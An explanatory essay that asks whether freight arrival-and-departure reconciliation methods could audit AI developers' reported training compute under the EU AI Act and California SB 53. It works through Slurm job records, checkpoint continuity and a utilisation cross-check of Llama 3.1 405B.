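# Can the arrival-and-departure reporting of logistics be used to audit AI developers' training-compute records?

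## Training compute and the records developers keep and file

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train an AI model. Researchers use it as a rough guide to how capable a model will be, because models trained with more compute have tended to perform better. Laws in the European Union and California place extra duties on companies whose models exceed a stated amount. Each company supplies its own figure. Whether anyone else can check that figure depends on what records training leaves behind and which of them reach a regulator.

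### From chips to training runs

An AI chip is a processor that does very many simple multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were originally designed to draw images. Their work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Nvidia's H100, used to train many large models of 2024 and 2025, has a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP per second in the common 16-bit format. That figure comes from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. The H100 runs about twice as fast in an 8-bit format, so a peak speed is hard to interpret unless the format is stated.

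No chip runs at its peak speed for long, because parts of it have to wait for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish. Utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into the computation the model needs, and Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so training a model with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in EU law, takes roughly seven million chip-hours.

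A cluster is a large group of chips on a network fast enough for them to work on one model together. Meta used 16,384 H100s and about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At 40% utilisation, that takes a little over two months of continuous training. Elon Musk's company xAI opened a cluster in Memphis in July 2024 with 100,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days.

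Scheduling software assigns work to chips. A job is one piece of work that this software starts and stops on a set of chips, and a training run is all the jobs that together produce one trained model. A large run is almost never a single job, because hardware breaks. Erben and colleagues report that something fails about every thirty minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. When a failure halts the work, the developer restarts it from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Further jobs follow the main phase, to adjust the model for particular uses or reward it for good answers. A run of two to four months, the usual length for a leading model in that study, therefore appears in the cluster's records as a long series of jobs, mixed in with experiments, tests and work on other models.

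### The traces a run leaves

The scheduler writes an entry for each job that records an identifier, the account that submitted the job, the chips it occupied, its start and stop times, and whether it finished or failed. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran gives chip-hours. The entry is a poor guide to what the job was for, since whoever submits a job usually also picks its name.

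The training program also keeps a log. Every few steps it records the time, the amount of data processed so far, the speed, and the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its data, which should fall as training goes on. Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, are a third trace. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts one checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model at about 810 gigabytes and a hundred at 81 terabytes, which it considers modest next to the storage a large cluster already has. Even so, a developer may delete old checkpoints simply to free up space, so a gap in the series proves little by itself.

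Other records come from outside the developer's own software. When a developer rents chips from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, that company collects usage data for billing and performance monitoring. A developer with its own cluster instead has invoices for chips and electricity. Power meters record how much electricity the site draws over time, and the draw rises when the chips are busy, regardless of which model they are running.

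Developers hold a good deal of this evidence but have to disclose very little of it. Erben and colleagues list what a developer should be ready to show a regulator: the clusters assigned to each phase of training, the utilisation achieved, the method of estimation and its assumptions, the duration, and the design of the model. They also advise regulators to consider accepting averages in place of logs for each chip, because individual logs become unwieldy at 100,000 chips. This is sensible advice for an authority with limited staff, but it makes the figure harder to audit later, because an auditor can see that a week is missing from a scheduler's record but not that it was left out of a total.

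### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act sets the lower of the two thresholds. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition consolidated to 27 July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Such a model is classed as having systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change this threshold. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

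The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks, after its model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The notification must include the information needed to show that the condition has been or will be met. In the same filing, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model that nobody notified, once it becomes aware of the model.

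The second of those starting points matters for an audit because it can fall before any training has happened. Erben and colleagues recommend that the duty begin when the developer commits its resources, between a few days and two weeks before the run starts. The evidence at that stage is a forecast, consisting of the planned number of chips, the expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest likely duration. An auditor could later compare the forecast with the record of what the cluster did, but that record is not in the filing.

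The developer records the history of the training run in technical documentation, which it gives to the authorities on request. *Annex XI* (2024) of the Act lists what the documentation must contain, including the computational resources used to train the model (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. These are quantities, and the list does not include scheduler entries or job records. Metered energy use could help check the compute figure, but where a developer does not know the energy consumption, the Annex allows an estimate based on the computational resources used. Such an estimate will agree with the compute figure even if the compute figure is false.

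The Commission's power to request information dates from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*. It covers the documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing compliance, as quoted in *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Job records and power readings seem to fit that phrase, but an official would have to ask for them.

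The European Commission also has a separate power to evaluate models, itself or through independent experts, and its *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how. The Commission may demand access to source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and this access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. The list is open-ended, but the items on it are better suited to inspecting the finished model than to reconstructing how the developer made it. For example, an inspector can tell a model's size from its weights, but not how many chip-hours it took to train.

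The Commission can enforce these requests with fines. In urgent cases where there is initial evidence of infringement, it can also keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open. It can reopen a closed case if its decision relied on "incomplete, incorrect, or misleading information", so a developer that files a false compute figure remains at risk if someone later discovers it.

California's threshold is ten times higher. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Reaching the threshold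 on H100s at 40% utilisation takes close to seventy million chip-hours. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists developers' main duties as publishing governance frameworks and transparency reports, reporting critical safety incidents and respecting whistleblower protections. That summary does not include a duty to file a compute figure. The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Developers themselves count the compute that determines whether the statute covers them.

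The California Legislature knew that a threshold of this kind would miss some models. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), it accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require additional legislation.

Executive Order 14110, a US federal order issued in 2023, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. It was revoked in 2025, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues record. Unlike the EU articles above, it required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s), regardless of what the cluster was used for.

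### Under-reporting and non-declaration

Erben and colleagues distinguish two ways a developer can escape these rules. It can declare a model but understate the compute, which frees it from the extra duties for models with systemic risk, or it can fail to declare the run at all, which frees it from every duty.

Training compute can be very easy to under-report. Seven million chip-hours on H100s amount to 5 × 10^24 FLOP at 20% utilisation, half the EU threshold, and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 60%, well above it. Both percentages are within the normal range. A developer that achieved 60% could write down 30%, report about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP and stay under the threshold without changing the start or stop time of any job. An auditor can still request the inputs behind the declared figure and compare them with other estimates of the same run.

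If a developer does not declare a training run, the auditor has no compute figure to check and no file to request. Examining the developer's submissions more closely will not help, because nothing in them is false. The auditor has to start with a list of who controls enough chips for a large run, then find out what those chips were doing. The American rule on clusters would have supplied part of such a list. The Commission would struggle to compile one alone, because around 75% of data centres lie outside Europe, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite.

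For both failures, the authorities start from what the developer chooses to tell them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that enforcement "rests on self-reporting" because no technical means of verifying training exists. They have a stake in this claim because they are proposing such a means, though they estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. Their preprint dates from June 2026, two months before the Commission's power to demand information took effect. That power changes what officials can obtain, but they still need another way to establish whether a log is genuine. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, similarly concludes that self-reporting under the rules in the EU, the United States and China does not replace outside verification.

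In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model makers and asked whether a reader could validate each one using only the material released with it. Only 21%, or about thirteen claims, passed. The usual faults were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and a lack of access to the setting in which the developer ran it. The claims were about performance, safety and reliability, so the result doesn't show that developers misstate their compute, but the same faults would easily carry over to compute figures. An outsider cannot check "Trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP" without knowing which jobs went into the sum, what utilisation the developer assumed and where the logs are.

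Freight companies face a similar demand for records. They report when goods leave one place and when they arrive at the next, so that others can check the reports for disagreements and gaps. Can auditors use the same method to check the records that AI developers keep and file about training compute, and what could a developer falsify that a carrier could not?

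## How logistics checks arrival and departure reports

Freight companies mostly can't watch goods in transit, so arrival-and-departure reporting relies on software that matches each departure record with a later arrival record. The checks test whether the reports are consistent, meaning that they agree with one another and with the rules for which events can follow which. The checks also cover completeness, meaning that the reports include every event and every item. The carrier, the company that moves the goods, writes many of these reports, and the warehouse or port terminal at either end often writes others.

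### One event, field by field

An event is one record of what happened to which item, where and when, and who reported it. EPCIS (Electronic Product Code Information Services) is a general format for such records from GS1, the organisation that runs the numbering system behind retail barcodes. Container shipping has a narrower format from the Digital Container Shipping Association (DCSA), which large shipping lines founded to agree on common data standards. GS1's *EPCIS Standard* (2022) and DCSA's *Event Components* divide up an event in similar ways:

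| Content | GS1 field | DCSA field |
|---|---|---|
| Which item | List of serial numbers, or a quantity of a class of goods | Container number |
| What happened | Business step, such as "shipping" | Code such as ARRI (arrived), DEPA (departed), LOAD (loaded) or GTOT (gated out) |
| When it happened | Event time | Event date and time |
| When someone recorded it | Record time | Event creation time |
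| Where | Read point and business location | Port, terminal or other facility |
| Fact or forecast | No separate field | Actual, planned or estimated |
| Who reported it | No separate field | Publisher, and its role (carrier, terminal, port authority and others) |
| Correction | Error declaration | Identifier of the retracted event |

Event time is when the movement took place, according to whoever reports it, and record time is when the database received the report. Under the GS1 standard, the database ignores any record time that a sender supplies and enters its own. *EPCIS 2.0 Events*, from the American retailer Walmart, gives suppliers an example with an event at 08:30:00 and a record time of 08:31:05. A supplier could put a false event time in that message but could not backdate the record, because Walmart's database sets the record time. A company that runs its own database controls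 both times. DCSA's creation time is part of the message that the publisher sends, so a cautious recipient also notes when the message arrived. Thomson Reuters' *Shipment tracking troubleshooting*, a help page for shipping software, tells users to compare the event date with the date of receipt when dates look inconsistent.

GS1 also separates what a reporter observed from what a reader may infer. If widget 23 enters building 5 through door 6 at 11:23 pm, the reporter has observed that the widget was at the door at that time. A reader may infer that it is now in building 5, but only if someone will record another event when it leaves. GS1 calls such inferences statements of "what ought to be". Most of what a tracking system displays is inference of this kind, because an item spends far more time between events than at them. If nobody records the widget's departure, the data show no gap and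 the widget still appears to be in building 5.

In EPCIS, nobody corrects an earlier event by deleting or editing it. In one of the standard's examples, a company reports shipping serial numbers 101, 102 and 103, but the customer also finds 104 in the delivery. The two agree that the shipping report was wrong, and the sender adds a new event for 104. If an event never took place, the reporter repeats it with an error declaration attached, and later searches return both versions. Walmart's *Error declaration* shows a supplier withdrawing a shipping report in this way about two hours after the supposed shipment. An auditor can see from these records how often a company changes its account, and when. DCSA's format also has a retraction message, which identifies the earlier event and must not include new content.

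### The checks as rules

Given a set of events, an auditor can apply five rules.

1. Pairing: every departure has one later arrival, and every arrival has an earlier departure.
2. One place: no item is in two places at the same time.
3. Order and travel time: events follow a possible sequence, and the time between two places is long enough for the journey.
4. Quantity: what arrives equals what left, minus any loss that someone has recorded.
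5. Deadline: no expected event is still missing when the time allowed for reporting it runs out.

Under the travel-time rule, the time between an item's departure from A and its arrival at B must be at least the distance between them divided by the vehicle's top speed. Checking the order of events doesn't require distances. A container cannot enter a terminal's gate straight after a crane has loaded it onto a ship, and a product that its owner has reported destroyed should not appear in any later event.

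The quantity rule applies to places as well as journeys. A warehouse's opening stock, plus arrivals, minus departures, should equal its closing stock, which someone can check by visiting and counting. In another GS1 example, a company reports shipping three items but the customer receives two, and notices because it is paying for three. The missing item is still in the sender's stock, so the sender voids that part of the shipment and the two companies reverse the bill.

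The deadline rule applies only when there is some reason to expect an event, such as a booking, a timetable or an earlier departure. Thomson Reuters' software marks a shipment as delayed once its estimated arrival time has passed without a delivery. GS1 also allows a company to record that an expected observation did not occur, which gives others an entry to check. If nobody booked a shipment or reported it leaving, no arrival is expected and no deadline is set.

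### A shipment with three faults

Suppose a container of 400 cartons travels from a warehouse in Milan to one in Zaragoza by truck, then ship, then truck. Everyone involved has 24 hours to report each event. All times below are in the same time zone.

| Event | Event time | Record time | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves Milan warehouse with 400 cartons | 1 June, 08:00 | 1 June, 08:04 | Milan warehouse |
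| Arrives at Genoa terminal | 1 June, 11:10 | 1 June, 11:12 | Genoa terminal |
| Leaves Genoa by ship | 2 June, 20:00 | 4 June, 09:00 | Shipping line |
| Arrives at Barcelona terminal | 3 June, 02:00 | 3 June, 16:05 | Barcelona terminal |
| Leaves Barcelona by truck | 4 June, 07:00 | 4 June, 07:01 | Barcelona terminal |
| Arrives at Zaragoza warehouse (expected 4 June, 12:00) | No report | No report | No report |

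The late report is of the ship's departure from Genoa, and the shipping line filed it 37 hours after the ship left. The timetable gave the departure as 20:00 on 2 June, so the deadline rule raises an alarm at 20:00 on 3 June, which clears when the report arrives 13 hours later. The pairing rule also raises an alarm before the report arrives, because from 16:05 on 3 June the system has a record of an arrival in Barcelona but no earlier departure from Genoa.

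The impossible time is the arrival in Barcelona. The crossing is about 350 nautical miles, and the reported times leave six hours for it, which would require 58 knots. Container ships rarely exceed 25. Nobody could have seen the problem before the late report came in, because until then the last known event was the container's arrival in Genoa almost 39 hours earlier, which left plenty of time for the voyage. The travel-time rule shows only that the two times cannot both be right. The record time helps to identify the wrong one. This terminal normally reports within minutes, so the ship probably docked at about 16:00, after an ordinary crossing of 20 hours.

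By the deadline of noon on 5 June, no arrival report has been filed in Zaragoza to match the truck's departure from Barcelona. The truck may have broken down, a thief may have taken the load, or the warehouse may have received it and forgotten to file a report, so someone has to telephone to find out. The quantity rule cannot be applied yet, because the terminals handled a closed container and nobody has counted the cartons since Milan.

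### Customs transit and excise movements

In commercial tracking, a missing arrival report may lead to nothing more than a phone call. When tax may be owed on the goods, the authorities use a stricter version of the same method.

EU customs transit lets a company move goods across EU territory before anyone has paid import duty on them. The company first lodges a declaration with the customs office of departure, which gives the movement a reference number and sets a time limit for reaching the office of destination. Customs may also seal the load. The offices share a computer system, so officials at the destination know the goods are coming. When the goods arrive, the office of destination reports the arrival, and then the results of any inspection, to the office of departure. The office of departure closes the movement if there are no discrepancies. If no arrival report comes in time, it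 opens an enquiry and asks the office of destination and the responsible company for evidence of where the goods went.

Before the goods leave, the company normally has to provide a financial guarantee, which can be a cash deposit or a promise from a bank or other guarantor to pay the duty if the company does not. Customs releases the guarantee for each movement once that movement closes properly. If nobody can show what happened to the goods, customs can claim the duty and call on the guarantee.

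The EU has a similar system for alcohol, tobacco and energy products that move between authorised premises with excise duty unpaid. Under Directive (EU) 2020/262, the sender submits an electronic document to its national authorities, and the goods may not leave until the authorities have checked it and issued a reference code. The recipient must file a report of receipt within five working days of the end of the movement, noting any shortage or excess. If the goods never arrive and nobody proves within four months of dispatch what happened to them, the law presumes that an irregularity occurred in the country of dispatch, and the duty can become payable there.

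Three features make this stronger than ordinary tracking. The authority learns of the movement before the goods leave, a different party has to close the movement, and the sender can lose money if that party does not report. The notification that AI developers owe the European Commission under Article 52 of the AI Act resembles the notice that opens such a movement. But no other party has to confirm how the training run ended, and the developer puts up no guarantee in advance. Even under the customs procedure, the authority cannot follow up a load that leaves without a declaration.

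### How good the reports are

Ordinary shipping data contain many errors and omissions even when nobody is trying to deceive. DCSA's *Track & Trace standard* describes staff reconciling reports of the same milestone by hand across incompatible data feeds, with gaps at the most important points. DCSA has a reason to emphasize these problems because it is promoting its own standard, but independent measurements are consistent with its description.

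The most detailed recent figures come from *Predicting data quality of event-based container trackers* (Hogendoorn, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. It uses 89,431 records of transport legs, where a leg is one container's journey on one vehicle. The company Poort8 collected the records through its tracking service between April and July 2025. The service took a fresh copy every working day, so the same leg can appear many times and there are fewer separate journeys than records.

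Reporters sometimes changed an "actual" arrival time after publishing it. Most of these revisions (86%) changed the time by less than four hours, but one changed it by 79 hours. About 65% of container events, such as loading and unloading, had no vehicle name, which the DCSA standard permits. As a result, Hogendoorn could not reliably follow containers inside terminals. This also affects the pairing rule, because two voyages can look like one if the reports of unloading and reloading are missing when a container changes ships. Some records had location codes that do not exist, which Hogendoorn had to replace by hand.

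Checking for unusual journey times did not solve these problems. For the route from Buenos Aires to Rotterdam, Hogendoorn took the middle half of recorded durations, about 716 to 824 hours, and extended that range on each side by one and a half times its width, a common statistical test for outliers. This gave a normal range of roughly 553 to 987 hours. Two containers fell outside it at 408 hours, and a week later an update lengthened their journey to 591 hours, within the range. But another container's expected duration rose from about 600 to 800 hours without leaving the range, so the test missed the change. The test also cannot distinguish a wrong entry from a real delay, because a blocked canal and a typing error can produce the same figure.

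Forecasts were less accurate than reports of past events. In the test data, about half of the estimated arrival times were more than a day off, and the share rose to about 61% for estimates that carriers published at least a week ahead. These errors are failed predictions, not false reports, but a deadline counted from an estimated arrival will be wrong by the same amount. Hogendoorn's best model for spotting bad estimates was right in 68% of the cases it flagged. Experts at Poort8 had asked for few false alarms and weighted one as heavily as fifty missed errors. That weighting may suit a company managing thousands of containers, but a regulator looking for one concealed training run would presumably accept far more false alarms to avoid missing it.

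Corrections can also take a long time. Prasad and Malaj (2017), in *Analysis of Inefficiencies in Shipment Data Handling*, studied the shipment milestones of one large freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for others. The median time to correct an operational error was 74 hours, ranging from 15 hours for cargo received from an airline to 448 hours for arrival at the destination hub. Staff corrected some events five or six times. The data are almost a decade old and come from one firm, but Maersk's *accuracy and timeliness* (2021) also describes delays of hours, and sometimes days, between an event and its report.

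Tolerances this wide would let a dishonest AI developer hide a substantial amount of compute. On the 16,384 chips Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, moving one job's recorded stop time by 79 hours would hide about 1.3 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation on H100s, that is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 18% of the EU threshold. But training records should need much less slack, because scheduling software records start and stop times automatically, while a shipping clerk may enter arrivals and departures days later. A compute auditor could reasonably ask a developer to explain a discrepancy of several hours.

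### Six conditions behind the method

The five rules work only if six conditions hold. Freight meets all six well enough for the method to be useful, though none perfectly.

Events have to happen at a clear boundary, so that two observers will usually agree on whether, for example, a container has passed through a gate or a ship has left a quay. GS1 illustrates this with doors, where movement should be recorded, and rooms, where stock should be counted.

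Checking departure reports against arrival reports requires a quantity that stays the same between one event and the next. If 400 cartons leave, 400 should arrive, or someone should account for the difference. This check is weaker when goods go into a factory. GS1 has a separate type of event for this, in which any of the inputs may have contributed to all of the outputs, so an auditor can no longer match items one to one.

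The auditor also needs a complete list of places and items. Containers have registered numbers, ports have standard codes, and excise authorities know which warehouses they have authorised. Goods can go to an unlisted warehouse without causing a discrepancy in the totals at listed places, and an unlisted item can go anywhere without causing one.

A second reporter is another party, with different interests, that records the same event. The customer in Zaragoza is paying for 400 cartons, so it has good reason to complain if only 398 arrive. In one of Hogendoorn's sample journeys, the shipping line Hapag-Lloyd reports the container's departure from India, and ECT, which operates the terminal in Rotterdam, reports the planned arrival there. Agreement between two such companies is better evidence than two entries by one of them, provided they aren't colluding.

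A shipment needs an identifier that stays the same from one event to the next. A container keeps its number when it moves from a ship to a truck, and without that number an auditor could not tell that the two reports concern the same journey. Opening the container and repacking its contents breaks the link unless someone records which cartons went where.

The last condition is that someone can inspect the contents. Customs officers can open a box to check what is in it. Matching reports can establish where the box went but not what it contains, so a sender can misdeclare cargo and the paperwork will still be in order.

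### The argument for transfer

Some of these conditions have obvious counterparts in AI training. A job starts on a set of chips and later stops, much as a container arrives at a terminal and later leaves. The case for using the logistics method on training compute can therefore take this form:

Premise 1: Where the six conditions hold, matching reports will expose most false or missing ones.

Premise 2: The start and stop of a job on a set of chips are events with a clear boundary.

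The third premise is that chip-hours are conserved. For a known set of chips, declared work, idle time and downtime must add up to full capacity. We call this check compute accounting.

Premise 4: An authority can draw up a closed list of the clusters and chips that could carry out a large training run.

Premise 5: Someone other than the developer, and with different interests, records the same jobs or something that closely tracks them.

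Premise 6: Jobs keep a lasting identity, so an auditor can tell which of them belong to one training run.

Premise 7: An inspector can establish what a job computed.

Conclusion: Matching reports of job starts and stops will expose most false or missing records of training compute.

The method still has some uses when one condition fails. Without a closed list of chips, an auditor could still test the records of a declared run, but a developer could train another model on unlisted chips. Without a second reporter, the developer's logs might agree perfectly because one company wrote all of them. If nobody can tell which jobs belong to the same model, the chip-hours may add up correctly while the total for a particular model is wrong. The conditions can also partly make up for one another. For example, thorough inspection of what jobs computed would reduce the need for a second reporter.

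Premise 1 is less certain than it looks, even in freight. The Delft and MIT studies measured delays, gaps and corrections in ordinary business, where most people filing reports want the goods to arrive. Neither study tested how often matching reports exposes a deliberate lie. When governments expect lies, as they do with untaxed alcohol and tobacco, they also require guarantees, restrict who may send and receive the goods, and keep the power to open the load.

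## Consistency: do the reported events agree with one another?

A cluster easily meets the first of the six conditions, that events happen at a clear boundary. Scheduling software assigns a particular set of chips to a job, later releases them, and records both times to the second.

But a clear start and end reveal little about what happens in between. A job can hold thousands of chips while it loads data, waits for a stuck machine or produces useless results. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that over three months ByteRobust, the Chinese company ByteDance's system for keeping large training jobs running, detected 5,948 failures that gave no error signal. It found them by looking for sudden fivefold jumps in the loss or in the size of the model's updates. In the scheduler's records, the hours before each detection look the same as productive ones.

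### Jobs as shipments

Slurm is scheduling software that many supercomputers and AI clusters use. SchedMD's *sacct*, the developer's manual for displaying job records, lists fields that correspond closely to those in freight:

| Freight | Cluster | Slurm field |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Job | Job ID, and a separate identifier for each attempt |
| Booking | Submission to the queue | Submit |
| Arrival | Job start | Start |
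| Departure | Job end | End |
| Place | Chips the job occupies | Node list, allocated resources |
| Reason for leaving | Completed, cancelled, out of time, hardware failure | State, failed node |
| Reporter | The scheduler | No separate field |

A node is one server, which in Meta's H100 cluster held eight chips.

In freight, a departure from Milan pairs with an arrival in Genoa, so the two records come from different sites. On a cluster, a job arrives at a set of chips and later leaves the same chips, much as a container enters and leaves a warehouse, and one piece of software writes both records.

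Four of the five logistics rules apply to compute jobs with small changes. Every job that started must have one end, unless it is still running. A chip can't belong to two jobs at once, unless the cluster allows sharing, which Slurm also records. A job must be submitted before it starts and start before it ends. Its deadline is its time limit, if it has one. Slurm stops a job that reaches its limit, so a record that shows it running much later is probably wrong. The fifth rule, on quantity, compares total chip-hours with the cluster's capacity, which tests completeness rather than consistency.

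The closest equivalent to a journey is the model's move from one job to the next. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family that includes Llama 3.1 405B, reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, or almost nine a day. Of these, 47 were planned. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of Spanish language models trained with Slurm, reports that staff had to submit a new job by hand after every error that interrupted training. Each new job continues from the latest checkpoint, so its first training step should follow the last saved one.

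Suppose one job on Meta's cluster saves its final checkpoint at step 40,000 and the next job begins at step 46,000. Each step processes about 16 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the records don't account for 96 billion tokens. At the speed Meta reports, 16,384 chips would need about ten hours to process them. Either a job is missing from the records or someone has changed a step number.

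An auditor also has to ask for records of every attempt to run a job. When Slurm puts an interrupted job back in the queue, it resets the submission time and gives the new attempt its own identifier. The standard output then shows only the latest attempt unless the user asks for duplicates. Slurm also counts how often a job has restarted, so a job with seven restarts should have eight records, and an honest developer who sends only the standard output could fail this check.

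### Slurm's search for unfinished jobs

Slurm already applies the pairing rule. Its controller, the program that manages jobs, tracks what is running now, while a separate database stores the history. Slurm's source code (*runaway job functions*) describes a runaway job as one that has a start time but no end time in the database and is absent from the controller. An administrator can find such jobs with a single command.

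Runaway jobs are common on honestly run clusters. In *Hundreds of "runaway" jobs*, Bartelt (2019) asked SchedMD for help with hundreds of them at one site. In the mailing-list thread *sacct issue* (2019), more than 20,000 messages had piled up because the database was overloaded, and Slurm was discarding reports that parts of jobs had started. A start without an end is therefore worth asking about, but it is weak evidence of deceit.

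The search also misses cases. *sacctmgr show runawayjobs not finding runawayjobs* (Jacobsen, 2017) describes a crash on the Edison supercomputer that left a 5,000-node job without an end time, which the search did not find. Staff noticed only because Edison appeared to have delivered twice as many hours in a day as it could. *Job cancelled into the future* (Dier, 2022) describes a job whose recorded cancellation time was in the future. The search also missed this job, presumably because it did have an end time. An auditor would need to check both that times are recorded and that they are possible.

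The repair is more worrying than the gaps. According to SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, the manual for Slurm's account-management command, the automatic fix marks a runaway job as completed and sets its end to the latest of its start, submission and eligibility times. That is normally the start time, so the job appears to have taken no time. In *Jobs that have completed show up as runaway jobs*, a support ticket about a software fault that lost records, SchedMD warned that usage would be incorrect after this fix. As an alternative, it suggested taking the true running times from notification emails and entering them in the database by hand.

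On 16,384 H100s, such a repair to a 24-hour job would erase about 393,000 chip-hours from the records. At 40% utilisation that is 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so eighteen such repairs would erase enough recorded computation to reach the EU threshold. Records that had failed the pairing test would then pass it. Under the EPCIS rules for freight, a correction stays beside the original report, but Slurm's repair changes the job's own record. An auditor should therefore look for large jobs marked as completed with a duration of zero, and ask for the notification emails or training logs from the same hours.

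### Two estimates of the same run

Job records give chip-hours, while the legal thresholds are in FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways for developers to estimate training compute in FLOP.

The hardware-based estimate starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes during training, the European Commission tells developers to apply the formula to each period separately and add the results. A full set of job records supplies N and L for every period.

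The parameter-based estimate starts from the model and its data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass, in which the model processes the token and makes a prediction, takes one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four operations. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, P counts only the ones in use.

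These estimates have no inputs in common, which is what makes the comparison useful. Setting them equal and solving for utilisation gives:

U = (6 × P × D) / (N × L × H)

This implied utilisation can be checked for plausibility, like the ship's speed between Genoa and Barcelona. A figure above 100% is impossible, since no chip exceeds its peak, and one far outside the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues consider typical needs an explanation. The formula also gives a minimum duration. Even at peak speed, 16,384 H100s would need at least 27 days to perform the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

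### Checking Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B dates from 2024 and is no longer near the frontier, but Meta published nearly all the figures that this check requires. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the parameter-based estimate is:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

The chip-hours come from Meta's model card, a fact sheet that developers publish with a model. The copy in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405-billion-parameter model. The card also gives a total of 39.3 million, but that covers three models of different sizes. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B DGXC Benchmarking* puts the H100's peak at 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second in the 16-bit format that Meta used. At full speed for all those hours, the chips could have performed:

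30.84 million × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP

Dividing the first result by the second gives an implied utilisation of 34.5%.

Meta reports 38% to 43%, depending on the number of chips and the sequence length. These percentages cover only the time when training was running, and Meta says that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the chip-hours on the card include the time lost to interruptions, the average over the whole period should be at least 34% to 39%, and 34.5% is at the low end of that range.

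A more exact count brings the figures closer. The simple formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues cite a count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP that includes this work, and it raises the implied utilisation to 37%. Most of Meta's training used 16,384 chips at 41% utilisation, and 90% of that is also about 37%. NVIDIA's figure of 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for one sequence of 8,192 tokens scales up to roughly 4.1 × 10^25 for the full data set.

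The match is good, though perhaps closer than the inputs justify. The card does not show how much of the 30.84 million hours went on tests, repeated work or later adjustment of the model, and the result depends on which phases count as training. Still, a large mistake in the token count or the chip-hours would have been obvious. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* gives the length of the training run as 54 days, although this was a sample from a longer run, as the article mentions further down. A full run of 54 days on 16,384 chips would mean 21.2 million chip-hours and an implied utilisation of 50%, well above anything Meta reported. At 16,384 chips throughout, 30.84 million hours would take about 78 days.

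Simple arithmetic reveals other honest errors in this literature. Meta's paper attributes 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs and gives the share as 30.1%, but it is 35.3%. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* repeats the 30.1%. It also reports that ByteRobust achieved 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 chips, with 38,236 explicit failures in the same period. Three per cent of three months is about 66 hours, or six seconds per failure, which is too short to restart a large job. The failure count probably includes many other jobs. A regulator that receives thousands of pages from developers will find many mistakes like these and must decide which to follow up.

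### How large a gap is suspicious?

Erben and colleagues propose a concordance test, in which the regulator asks for both estimates and compares them. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten, or a mismatch with other information the developer has disclosed, as evidence of non-compliance. They report that honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, particularly when someone has to guess part of the information.

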